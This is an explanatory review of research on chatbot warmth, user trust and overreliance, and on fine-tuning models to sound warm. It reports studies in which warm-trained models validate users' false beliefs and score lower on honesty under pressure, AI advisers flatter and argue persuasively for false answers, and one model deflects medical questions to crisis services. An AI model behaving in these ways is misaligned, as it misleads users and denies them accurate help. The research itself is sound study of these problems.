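An indirect effect is the product of two numbers:

indirect effect = rise in social presence caused by Kai × extra trust that goes with each point of social presence

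Suppose Kai raises social presence by 1 point and, among people who used the same chatbot, each extra point of presence goes with 0.3 points more reported trust. The indirect effect is then 0.3. If people trust Kai and InfoBot equally overall, something else about Kai must have lowered trust by 0.3 points. For instance, its chatty answers might have seemed less precise.

The experiment gives good evidence only for the rise in presence. The researchers randomly assigned people to Kai or InfoBot, so a difference in presence between the two groups must come from the chatbots or from chance. The link between presence and trust is a correlation, like the one in the ChatGPT survey, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign how much presence people felt with the same chatbot. Someone enthusiastic about AI may feel more presence and also trust the answers more, without either causing the other.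 People rated presence and trust after the chat, so trust might even have made the chatbot seem more present.

The experiment found no clear overall difference in trust between Kai and InfoBot, which is the result that matters to someone choosing between them. It is plausible that Kai raised trust indirectly, through social presence, while something else about it lowered trust. If so, a designer could remove whatever lowered trust and keep the benefit of social presence, but the experiment didn't identify the cause.

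People's general view of AI mattered more for trust than the chatbot's style did. Silva Luna and colleagues combined participants' attitudes to AI, knowledge of it and use of it into one index. Each point on the index went with 0.76 points more trust in the article experiment and 0.48 more in the chat. But people who scored high responded to the style about as much as everyone else did, so familiarity with AI didn't seem to reduce the style's influence.

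### Jokes, sympathy and gradual typing

A trust rating given at the end of a conversation may not show how trust changed during it. Researchers in Germany had 36 people watch a nine-and-a-half-minute recorded conversation in which an AI answered questions about nutritional supplements. As they watched, viewers moved a slider between 0 and 100 to show how trustworthy the AI seemed. The researchers had written the AI's answers from checked sources and added a few jokes and sympathetic remarks.

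The average rating was 66, but it fell below 40 after every joke and then quickly recovered. It was highest after the AI named its sources, drew careful distinctions or explained the risks of supplements. Sympathetic remarks had less effect. The rating dropped to about 51 after one of them and didn't change noticeably after the other three.

The viewers who were interviewed often found the jokes unprofessional or fake, and one said the jokes seemed designed to win trust but had the opposite effect. Some thought the sympathetic remarks sounded like stock phrases they could ignore.

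When 503 people watched the same recording online, their ratings moved less. About three quarters of them belonged to two moderately trusting groups whose ratings dropped after jokes. Another 18.5% trusted the AI highly almost throughout, even after jokes. Nobody in either study saw a version without jokes, so we don't know whether jokes lower trust by the end of a conversation. Some people may also have used the slider to show annoyance. Still, the brief drops suggest that humour and sympathy affect people differently, even though both could count as human-like style.

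Another German team tested text that appears gradually, as if someone were typing it. They gave 1,059 people the same information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, either gradually or all at once under headings. The source was either a chatbot named ChatAI or a scientist named Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt. Readers found the gradual text more objective and more credible, and they trusted its source more, whether that was the chatbot or the professor. The researchers had expected gradual text to seem less objective because it resembles human conversation. The headings may also have made some difference, since only the all-at-once version had them.

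Readers trusted the scientist more than the chatbot, by 5.64 to 5.11 on a seven-point scale. This also surprised the researchers, who had expected the chatbot to benefit from the machine heuristic. But both sources gave the same text, so the comparison tests the effect of who readers thought was speaking. It doesn't show that a chatbot would gain trust by sounding like the scientist.

In an earlier experiment, the same team used a disclaimer to try to make people more careful. They showed 508 people a conversation with ChatAI about sunscreen, and some first read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its answers might be of poor quality. The disclaimer didn't significantly change how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. More than half of the participants later failed a question about what they had learned about its data sources, but excluding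 them left the result much the same.

Readers may have ignored the warning partly because it was general and gave them no reason to doubt any particular sentence. In this case, ignoring it did them no harm, because everything ChatAI said about sunscreen was correct.

### Feeling cared for and following advice

Someone can trust an adviser's competence, or trust that the adviser cares about them. *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, a student thesis by Su at the University of Washington, measured the two separately. The 227 American participants read a chatbot's advice to a woman named Anna, who had either received a security alert about her Google account or wondered whether to keep wearing a mask on the bus. Some participants read versions with higher stakes, such as one in which Anna was in her seventies and had heard that another outbreak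 was coming.

Some participants read a precise reply, a short numbered list of steps. Others read a supportive reply, which acknowledged Anna's worries and invited her to say more. Those who read the supportive reply rated the chatbot as more caring, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. They also rated it 0.26 points lower on competence, though that difference wasn't quite statistically significant.

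People who had more confidence in the chatbot's competence were more willing to follow its advice, whether the risk was low or high. People who felt more strongly that it cared were more willing to follow its advice only when the risk was low. If this holds more widely, a warm tone mostly builds a kind of trust that people don't rely on for serious decisions.

The thesis is only a first step toward showing that. Su didn't assign people to feel more or less trust, so the link between trust and willingness is again a correlation. The supportive replies were several times as long as the precise ones and contained extra advice, yet people rated them only slightly more supportive (5.69 against 5.36). Participants also said what they would do in Anna's place rather than making a decision of their own.

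*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), a later study by the ChatGPT survey team, examined decisions as well as trust. The researchers told 407 people in the UK about a fictional city that planned to build a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants voted on this budget, talked to an assistant running on GPT-5.4 that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and then voted again.

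The assistant used the same arguments with everyone, but its warm version praised people's questions and added emojis. The researchers also tested having the assistant relate its points to the participant's work or hobbies. Neither change significantly affected trust or the final vote.

The plain, impersonal assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding either warmth or a personal touch alone reduced this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, but an assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the emojis may have looked unprofessional and that personal references may have seemed out of place in a neutral voice, but they didn't test either idea. Warmth and the personal touch also changed the length and readability of the answers, and neither had a significant effect on its own once the analysis accounted for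 these changes.

Critics of human-like style might welcome the finding that warmth didn't make the assistant more persuasive, but it also weakens the case for removing warmth as a safeguard. With every style, including the plain one without compliments or emojis, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation.

### Why the results differ

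The results differ partly because the researchers varied different features. Jokes, gradual typing and the word "I" had different effects on trust, and in a chatbot that combines several features, such as Kai or Alex, one that raises trust may cancel out another that lowers it.

The results also depend on what the human-like chatbot is compared with. Silva Luna and colleagues included an article that described the chatbot in neither way, but they had no neutral chatbot to compare with Kai and InfoBot. The plain versions in recent experiments are also fairly friendly already. In the flood experiment, participants rated the neutral assistants 4.49 out of 7 for warmth, above the middle of the scale, so the researchers were comparing a friendly chatbot with a friendlier one. A bigger contrast, such as a warm chatbot against a bare list of search results, might affect trust more, but it would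 also change much besides the tone.

Results also depend on whether a study measures the trust people report or the trust they act on. People risk nothing by choosing a higher number on a questionnaire. In the flood experiment, warmth and the personal touch changed people's confidence in the experts but not their votes. The trust game put real money at stake, but it tested whether people expected a fair share of the points. For someone reading an AI's findings, a more useful measure would be whether they check an answer before acting on it. Cohn and colleagues came close by asking people whether they would check each answer against other sources, though they didn't observe whether anyone did. Neither the use of "I" nor the voice made an overall difference to what people said they would do.

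None of these experiments varied whether the chatbot's answers were right. Alex talked about everyday subjects, Anna's chatbot gave sensible advice in every version, and the flood assistant argued about a budget question designed to have no correct answer. Kai and InfoBot explained science, but the researchers didn't plant errors in their answers. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites another experiment in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was objectively worse.

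## Can people tell right answers from wrong ones in a friendly, fluent conversation?

People are often bad at telling a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones unless they already know something about the subject. If they find out afterward which answers were right, they can at least learn how much to trust the chatbot overall. The evidence that a warm tone makes the problem worse is weak, because few experiments have varied both the tone and the accuracy of the answers.

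### A warm chatbot with the web open

*The Decision to Verify*, by the same team as the ChatGPT survey and the flood experiment, varied both. Its 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was right for three questions, chosen at random, and wrong for the other three. Participants could question the chatbot, search the web or ask another AI before deciding, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

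Some participants saw neutral answers, and others saw the same answers rewritten in a warm style. The warm versions began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended with an offer to explore the topic further. Because both versions gave the same information, the study isolates the effect of tone better than most.

Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer, but it raised the odds of agreeing with a right one by nearly as much. The table shows approximate agreement rates estimated from the researchers' statistical model, not raw counts. The rates are for a participant whose first answer from the chatbot was wrong and who had average scores on everything else in the model.

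| Chatbot's answer | Neutral chatbot | Warm chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 35% | 53% |
| Right | 75% | 85% |

The researchers emphasise the effect on wrong answers because it was statistically significant (p = 0.030), while the effect on right answers was not quite significant (p = 0.057). But the two effects are almost the same size, so they are no evidence that warmth works differently on wrong answers. When all the answers were analysed together, the effect on agreement was also not quite significant (p = 0.077). By the value formula, the changes in the table would almost exactly cancel out for a model that is right 90% of the time, if a mistake does five times as much harm as a right answer does good.

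Warmth had no significant effect on how many questions people got right. It could still have led them to accept more wrong answers, because someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer had three options left, two of them wrong, and could still get the question wrong.

Six trivia questions are a small basis for a general conclusion about warmth, and several had debatable answers. One question asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The researchers counted 2009 as right and the chatbot's answer of 2000 as wrong, but they acknowledge that 2000 is correct on another reading of the question. Another question asked which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. They counted Colombia as right and Venezuela as wrong, though Wikipedia ranked Venezuela higher. Someone who agreed with the chatbot on these questions may have had good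 reasons.

The statistical model also adjusts for people's trust in chatbots and for how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot. The researchers asked about both after people had seen the chatbot's answers, so warmth could have influenced what people reported, and adjusting for those reports could then distort the estimated effect of warmth. The experiment gives some reason to think that warmth makes people agree more, but showing that it makes them worse at spotting errors would require a much larger set of questions.

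### Who checked, and what helped

People differed greatly in how much they checked. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere and more likely to ask the same chatbot more questions. Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked.

Whether an answer was right also made no detectable difference to how often participants checked it. If they could sense when an answer was wrong, they would have checked wrong answers more often, but they seem to have checked answers out of habit.

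Visiting more ordinary websites wasn't associated with greater accuracy. One likely reason is that the researchers took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so a quick search could turn up the same mistake. Checking might work better for questions on which reliable sources agree.

The researchers suggest using a second AI to check the first, because people who consulted other AI tools more than their fellow participants got more answers right. But people did no better on the questions for which they consulted more AI tools than they usually did, so those who use several tools may just be better at this kind of task. The link between tool use and accuracy was also clear only when the chatbot was right, so a second AI may have reassured people about right answers more than it exposed wrong ones.

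Participants who knew terms such as "hallucination" and "large language model" tended to catch more of the wrong answers, but participants tended to catch fewer when they felt familiar with a question's topic. They generally rated their familiarity as low, so the familiarity result is weak evidence about experts.

### An adviser people liked

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) had 31 people play investors with particular goals. Each person discussed four shares with an extroverted, agreeable AI adviser and another four with a conscientious, more reserved one. The results seem at first to show that people prefer a worse source if it has a pleasant manner.

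Participants then ranked the shares. The average correlation between their rankings and an expert's was 0.12 when they used the extroverted adviser and 0.26 when they used the conscientious one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Yet people were more willing to use the extroverted adviser (5.46 versus 4.89 on a seven-point scale).

The difference in guidance is much less certain than the difference in preference. With only four shares to rank, random rankings produce widely varying correlations, and two averages over 31 people would often differ by 0.14 by chance. The higher trust is also uncertain. People felt significantly more comfortable relying on the extroverted adviser only when both advisers had correctly understood what they wanted, and they thought the two were about equally knowledgeable.

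A related experiment with 29 people is better evidence that users can't judge the quality of advice. Takayanagi and colleagues compared a generic adviser with one that tailored its advice to the investor's goals. When the tailored adviser identified those goals correctly, the average correlation between people's preferences and the expert's was 0.48, compared with 0.11 for the generic adviser. When it got them wrong, the correlation was −0.23, so people tended to prefer the wrong shares. But people whose goals it identified correctly didn't rate it significantly higher than the generic adviser for understanding their needs (5.91 against 5.76). The researchers gave neither adviser a particular personality, so this failure doesn't depend on a charming manner.

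### The same text in a chat window

In an early study of conversation, *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments with 1,222 people in total. Participants saw a chatbot type out some information, heard a voice assistant read it, or read it as a static encyclopedia entry. Half of the texts were accurate, and the rest contained factual errors or internal contradictions.

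People generally found the accurate texts more credible, but in both experiments the difference was smaller with the voice assistant than with the encyclopedia. With the typing chatbot, the difference was significantly smaller only in the second experiment. Ease of reading probably doesn't explain the chatbot result, since people found the typed and static texts about equally easy to take in. But they felt more strongly that they were dealing with an intelligent being when the text appeared gradually.

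In the sunscreen experiments, gradual typing also made text more credible, but all of that text was true. If gradual typing makes false text more credible too, readers become less able to tell true from false. However, Anderl and colleagues tested only the appearance of a conversation, because participants couldn't ask the chatbot anything.

In a newer experiment, *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) presented 405 people with the same health claims in the form of a ChatGPT conversation, an article or a forum post. The false claims seemed more credible in the ChatGPT and forum versions than in the article. Forum posts come from people, so belief in the objectivity of machines can't be the whole explanation. But the experiment used only two false claims, one promoting urine therapy and the other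 denying that most people with high blood pressure need drugs, so the result may depend on those topics.

### Learning from an adviser's mistakes

Regular users might learn from experience how far to trust a chatbot. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. One question was whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth the same size would be smoother.

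Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and could change their answers. On the first four, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback.

The researchers told these advisers which answer to argue for and allowed them to make things up. The experiments therefore show how well people resist a capable persuader. Resisting one may be harder or easier than noticing an ordinary assistant's accidental errors.

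The table shows how often the adviser won people over on the fifth question. A dash means that the researchers didn't test that record.

| Experiment | Adviser and feedback | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI conversation, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | AI conversation, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | AI conversation, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
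| 3 | AI conversation, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | One-line AI hint, feedback | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3 | One-line AI hint, no feedback | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 | AI conversation, feedback | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Human conversation, feedback | 51% | 45% | – |

Rates were higher in the first two experiments partly because the fifth question was one the participant felt unsure about. In the third experiment, the fifth question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser argued for the wrong answer.

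When people got feedback, they relied much less on an adviser that had been wrong, but without feedback the adviser's record made no detectable difference. In the third experiment, the unhelpful adviser did slightly better than the helpful one (48% against 38%), but chance could easily explain the gap.

Feedback helped people judge the adviser, but it didn't help them tell which of its answers to doubt. In the terms used earlier, feedback can improve calibration without improving discrimination. In the third experiment, the 67% who followed the previously helpful adviser gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Relying on a source that has been right four times out of four is reasonable, but it can lead people to accept the source's mistakes.

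People sometimes noticed that an adviser was unreliable, but they didn't always act on it. In the first experiment, they rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed it 61% of the time. In the second, when they got no feedback, they correctly recalled that the always-right adviser had made fewer errors, but they were no more likely to follow it.

In the fourth experiment, people went with the AI's answer in 83% of first disagreements, before it had any track record. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI and lose it when they learn of errors.

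People were better at resisting false answers when they were confident in their own. Across the experiments, when people were 50% confident, the AI was only an estimated one percentage point or so more successful arguing for the truth than for a false answer. At 90% confidence, the difference was about 17 points, mainly because people who were already right kept their answers. But confidence is an unreliable guide to whether an answer is right, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

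### What the conversation adds

The hints in the third experiment gave an answer without reasons. They changed people's minds on the fifth question 17% of the time, compared with 42% for conversations. Feedback on the adviser's record mattered in both cases, so people don't need a relationship with a chatbot to learn how reliable it is.

Conversation also seems to have helped people tell true claims from false ones. When people who got no feedback disagreed with the adviser on the first four questions, conversations persuaded them 81% of the time if the adviser was right and 48% if it was wrong. Hints persuaded them 25% and 32% of the time, so hints were no more persuasive when the adviser was right. This supports the idea that people benefit from being able to question an explanation, though they still accepted nearly half of the false ones.

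Part of that benefit may come from the AI sometimes failing to keep up a false argument. On one question, it was told to argue that a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would reach half its ten-day size on day 5. The correct answer is day 9, and in 54% of those conversations the AI admitted that day 5 was wrong. Across all the questions, it gave in during 8% of conversations when defending a false answer, but in only one of 1,467 when defending a true one. We don't know whether questioning would expose a chatbot's accidental errors as easily.

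The fourth experiment compared an AI adviser with human advisers given the same instructions. Across all five questions, participants ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65%. On the last question, the human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when they argued for the truth but only 33% when they argued for a falsehood. The AI succeeded 78% of the time when it argued for the truth and 63% when it argued for a falsehood.

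These figures fit the critics' argument that a model, unlike most people, sounds just as fluent when it is wrong. But the difference between the human and AI gaps wasn't statistically significant. The AI's messages were also about four times as long as the human ones and usually better informed, so they differed in more than fluency.

The researchers classified what advisers said but didn't vary how friendly they were. When the AI flattered a participant in its first message, its odds of winning a disagreement were about two and a half times as high, even after the researchers accounted for how the participant had opened the conversation. This doesn't show that flattery caused the success, because the AI may have flattered people who already seemed easy to persuade.

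The AI tended to be less persuasive when it used friendly phrases such as "I get why you'd think that", perhaps because it used them with people who resisted. That link disappeared when the researchers analysed several strategies together, but flattery was still linked to greater persuasion. The newer model in the fourth experiment flattered far less than the older one but was still very persuasive.

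### Right answers that people reject

Most of these experiments focus on people who accept wrong answers, but some also show how often people reject right ones. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, people rejected 24% of the adviser's right answers on the fifth question and 18% of its wrong ones. The difference could be due to chance, but people did not reject wrong answers more often than right ones. Feedback can make this problem worse. After four wrong answers, 39% of people rejected the adviser's fifth answer, though the researchers had made it right about half the time.

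General suspicion had a similar drawback in the trivia experiment. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot caught more of its wrong answers, but they also rejected more of its right ones and were slightly less accurate overall. When asked how they decided what to believe, 31 participants said they distrusted chatbots by default, and 19 said they trusted them by default.

People also misjudge information outside AI conversations. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero cite a meta-analysis with more than 190,000 participants, in which people rejected true information more often than they accepted false information. A warning that makes readers doubt everything could therefore do harm even if it prevents some mistakes.

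Experiments can also make overreliance look more common than it would be with an accurate model, because they include so many wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 answers right, and a reader accepts 80% of the wrong answers and rejects 10% of the right ones. The reader would then accept four wrong answers and reject nine or ten right ones.

If warmth makes people more willing to agree, it might also reduce underreliance. The trivia experiment's estimates suggest that it does, and this evidence is nearly as strong as its evidence that warmth increases overreliance. Anyone who cites the study against friendly chatbots should mention both effects.

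### Questions people ask in real conversations

Biswas and Lin's records show how people respond to chatbots outside experiments. Overall, 28.7% of replies asked for support or disputed an answer, but the rate varied widely between conversations. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, the most sceptical tenth had rates of about 71% or more.

These sceptical conversations made up 14.0% of those that began with a request for technical help and 12.4% of those that began with a search for information, but only 5.2% of those about writing. Feedback may partly explain the difference, since someone who runs a chatbot's code and gets an error message has an immediate reason to object. But Biswas and Lin didn't measure whether the answers were right, so we can't tell whether the answers people questioned were wrong.

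People may also ask a chatbot follow-up questions without checking its answers. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the answers of a chatbot that 77 people used to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. Some of those who accepted more errors had hesitated and asked a follow-up question, then accepted the chatbot's answer anyway. They also tended to skip the task instructions and copy whole passages. People who caught more errors read the task carefully at the start and worked more independently once they had checked the chatbot's reply.

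A follow-up question in a chat record might look like healthy scepticism whether or not the user is checking the answer. A better test is whether the user looks at evidence from outside the chatbot and changes their mind when the chatbot's answer is wrong.

### Why feedback is often missing

In the laboratory, feedback came within minutes and was always correct. Ordinary users rarely get feedback that useful. They tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know, so they can't easily spot errors. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial, dietary or career advice may take a long time to appear and depend on many other things. Historical and political questions may never get a final answer.

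Someone who reads a chatbot's summary of a climate model or a cancer study usually can't test it the way a programmer can run code or a mathematician can check a formal proof in Lean. They could consult an expert or read the original paper, but this takes time and may require knowledge they don't have.

Patients who follow medical advice often learn little from the outcome about whether it was right. Suppose a chatbot recommends velarin, an imaginary drug described as lowering the yearly risk of another stroke from 10% to 8%. A patient who takes it for a year without a stroke may conclude that the chatbot was right. But 92% of patients taking it would have no stroke if velarin works as described, and 90% would have none if it does nothing, so the good outcome is almost no evidence for the advice. A stroke would be nearly as uninformative, since 8% of patients would have one even if the drug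 works. Detecting such a difference reliably takes a trial with thousands of patients, so a chatbot could be wrong about velarin for years without any of its users finding out from their own experience.

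## Does training a model to sound warm or convincing make it less accurate?

Training a model to sound warm can make it wrong more often, but researchers disagree about how much of this effect comes from the warmth rather than the training itself. Training a model to win approval or persuade people can make its answers more convincing but no more accurate, and sometimes less accurate.

### Five models made warmer

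The 7.43-point rise in errors cited earlier comes from an experiment that Ibrahim and colleagues published in *Nature* in April 2026. They started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 chatbot replies. They told GPT-4o to rewrite each reply as if the user's closest friend were speaking, while keeping the facts unchanged. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and two sizes of Llama. Human raters confirmed that the fine-tuned models sounded warmer.

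The original and warm versions then answered 500 trivia questions, 500 questions that invite popular misconceptions, 500 medical exam questions and 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. They answered in free text, as a chatbot would, and GPT-4o marked the answers.

Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. In a plain-language summary, Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a user who asks whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models say it can't, but a warm one might reply that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief!"

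The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. When the user sounded sad, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model, and 11 points when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London".

Sycophancy accounts for only part of that last figure. In the same analysis, the warm models made 7.6 points more errors even when the user stated no belief, so the false belief added about 3.4 points.

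### Where "10 to 30 points" comes from

The abstract reports that error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 7.43. Detailed results in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), explain most of the difference. They list each model's accuracy for 18 kinds of message. The table shows how much warm training lowered accuracy, in percentage points, for four of them.

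| Model | Question alone | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

Across all the kinds of message, about a third of the losses are 10 points or more. Nearly all of these come from Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B, and the largest is the 27.5 in the table. The abstract's range therefore describes the worse combinations of model and message, and 7.43 is a better typical figure. Each figure is an average over the four sets of questions, so the loss on a single set could be larger.

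The accuracy loss averaged 11.9 points when users expressed sadness. Compared with the loss on the question alone, it was much larger in Qwen-32B and both Llamas, but smaller in Mistral-Small and GPT-4o.

GPT-4o's drop in accuracy looks small partly because it made few mistakes to begin with. On the questions alone, its error rate rose from about 8% to 12%, or about 50% more wrong answers.

### Ruling out other causes

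Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways that have nothing to do with style, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations.

The first was that the models had simply become less capable. On two standard tests, one of multiple-choice general knowledge and one of school mathematics, the warm versions did about as well as the originals, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm versions also refused harmful requests about as often as before, so a developer relying on these tests would have missed most of the problem.

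Answer length did not fully explain the warm models' extra errors. Their answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877 for the originals, and longer answers tended to be more accurate, but only by about 0.3 points per 100 characters. After adjusting for length, the researchers still found that errors rose by 6.99 points.

The most important check was whether fine-tuning on these conversations would lower accuracy even without the warmth. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with the replies rewritten in a "cold" style that was direct, concise and unemotional. Qwen-32B and GPT-4o stayed close to their original accuracy, and Llama-70B improved, by about 7 points on the questions alone.

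Finally, the researchers told the original models to be warm using a system prompt, a set of standing instructions given before the conversation. The effects were smaller and less consistent. Qwen-32B lost 4 points on the questions alone and 9 when the user stated a false belief. Llama-70B gained 4 points on the questions alone and lost about as many when a sad user stated a false belief.

The researchers left out most refusals, and the original Llamas declined far more medical questions than their warm versions did (633 against 50 for Llama-70B). If those questions were especially hard, the warm Llamas lost accuracy by answering questions that the originals had declined. This can't explain GPT-4o's drop in accuracy, because both of its versions declined about equally often.

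### The reply: was it the training?

The *Nature* study had no neutral control, a model trained on the same conversations with their tone unchanged. Shi and colleagues added one in October 2026. They fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters each on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, training one version of each model on ChatGPT's original replies and another on warm rewrites.

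The table shows how the scores changed, in percentage points, on four of the eleven tests. The first number in each cell is for training on the original replies, and the second is for training on the warm ones.

| Test | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
| Trivia | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
| Medical exam | −2 / −3 | −3 / −4 | −10 / −9 |
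| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | −16 / −8 | +32 / +34 | −26 / −11 |

On the first three tests, training on the original replies reduced the models' accuracy about as much, on average, as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to a mismatch between the training data and the tests. The training conversations are long and casual, while the tests consist of single factual questions, so a model that adapts to the conversations may get worse at the questions.

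They then trained the same models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely, with warm replies written by GPT-4o. This time, scores for misconceptions, trivia and medicine changed by no more than 3 points. Some of the medical examples came from the training portion of the exam collection used for the medical test, which may have offset any loss of accuracy there. But the trivia and misconceptions scores also held up, and neither of those tests was among the listed training sources.

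The warm models' errors on plain trivia questions are another reason to doubt that warmth caused all of the original losses. Ibrahim and colleagues expected warm models to make more mistakes because warm people avoid contradicting others, and the persona selection model would lead us to expect the same. But when someone asks a trivia question without suggesting an answer, there is nothing to contradict. Reluctance to disagree can't easily explain why the warm models got more of those questions wrong, whereas general damage from fine-tuning can.

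### Why did cold training do no harm?

If fine-tuning on casual conversations in itself reduces accuracy, the cold models should have become less accurate. Shi and colleagues don't explain why they didn't, but several differences between the two experiments might explain it.

Shi and colleagues trained their models on about five times as many conversations, counting repeats, as the *Nature* study used for its open models. Their learning rate, which controls how much each example changes a model, was twice as high. Their models were also much smaller than the ones that received cold training. In the *Nature* study, only the smallest model, Llama-8B, lost general knowledge, and it had no cold version.

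The training text also differed, because GPT-4o had rewritten every cold reply, while the neutral replies were ChatGPT's own, from 2023 or earlier. A model trained to imitate an older, weaker one may pick up some of its mistakes. Cold replies are also closer in style to answers on a factual test, so cold training may have helped the models in one way while harming them in another. If those effects cancelled out, the cold control would not reveal either of them.

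The test format may also matter. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of the misconceptions and medical questions. In the *Nature* study, warm models did worse when they wrote free text but mostly kept their accuracy on a multiple-choice test. If warmth makes a model less accurate only when it writes free text, most of Shi and colleagues' tests would miss the effect.

### The drop in honesty

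In Shi and colleagues' own results, the best evidence that warmth lowers scores comes from MASK, which compares a model's statements under pressure with its stated beliefs when asked neutrally. In one item, the user demands an article proving that the moon landing was a hoax. After warm training on the well-matched data, scores fell by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen and 13 for DeepSeek. The same training had little effect on most other scores, so a mismatch between the data and the tests is a poor explanation for these drops.

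The researchers didn't train a neutral version on these data, but they trained one with the task-specific tones described earlier. That version scored higher than the warm one on MASK in all three models, by 15, 29 and 7 points. Being less warm may not be the only reason, because this version also learned a firm tone for questions that invite flattery, which could have taught it to correct people.

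MASK scores also vary a lot for reasons that are hard to identify. The test has only 125 items, so a 9-point drop could easily be chance, though a 23-point drop could not. Training on ordinary ChatGPT replies raised Qwen's score by 32 points and lowered DeepSeek's by 26. In that earlier round, the warm version of every model scored higher than the neutral one, which shouldn't have happened if warmth reliably made models less honest.

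Prompting is a cleaner test than training, because badly matched training data can't affect the result. Shi and colleagues gave two models the warm prompt from the *Nature* study. GPT-4o-mini's mathematics score fell from 91.5% to 84.6%, and its trivia score from 73.2% to 62.0%, though the trivia test may have marked some correct paraphrases as wrong. Llama's medical reasoning score halved, from 43.4% to 21.7%, but its mathematics score rose from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because the longer prompt helped it organise its work.

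These results are inconsistent, but they show that telling a model to be warm can lower its accuracy even without further training. Reserving warmth for emotional subjects may reduce the harm. With a prompt that did this, GPT-4o-mini scored 90.4% in mathematics and 74.6% in trivia, close to its scores with a plain prompt.

The results of the two studies also differ for emotional users. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to their questions and tested the models they had trained on matched data. On medical reasoning, the original Llama's score fell 14 points and the warm model's fell 4. The original model sometimes responded to an upset user by recommending crisis services instead of answering the question.

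### An experiment that could decide it

The total damage from warm training has two parts:

rise in errors = (errors after neutral training − errors before training) + (errors after warm training − errors after neutral training)

When a model trained to sound warm becomes less accurate, the loss can come from the training itself and from the warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues measured the combined loss. Shi and colleagues measured each part separately, but on small models and mostly with tests that may not be sensitive to warmth.

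A decisive experiment would train the five models from the *Nature* study on neutral replies as well as warm and cold ones. The same model would rewrite all three sets of replies and keep them equally long. The experiment would use the original free-text questions, with and without sadness and false beliefs, and repeat each training run several times. If the neutral models lost as much accuracy as the warm ones, Shi and colleagues would be right. If they kept their accuracy, as the cold ones did, most of the 7.43 points would be due to warmth. Repeating the experiment with well-matched data would show whether better data prevents the accuracy loss caused by warmth or only the loss caused by training.

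The instructions for the warm rewrites asked for a friendly tone, reassurance and "acknowledging and validating their feelings". Models trained on such replies might learn to validate whatever a user says. A fourth set of replies, just as friendly but plainly correcting the user's mistakes, would show whether friendliness does any harm without the validation. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on this kind of "warm but honest" disagreement, possibly drawn from skilled therapists.

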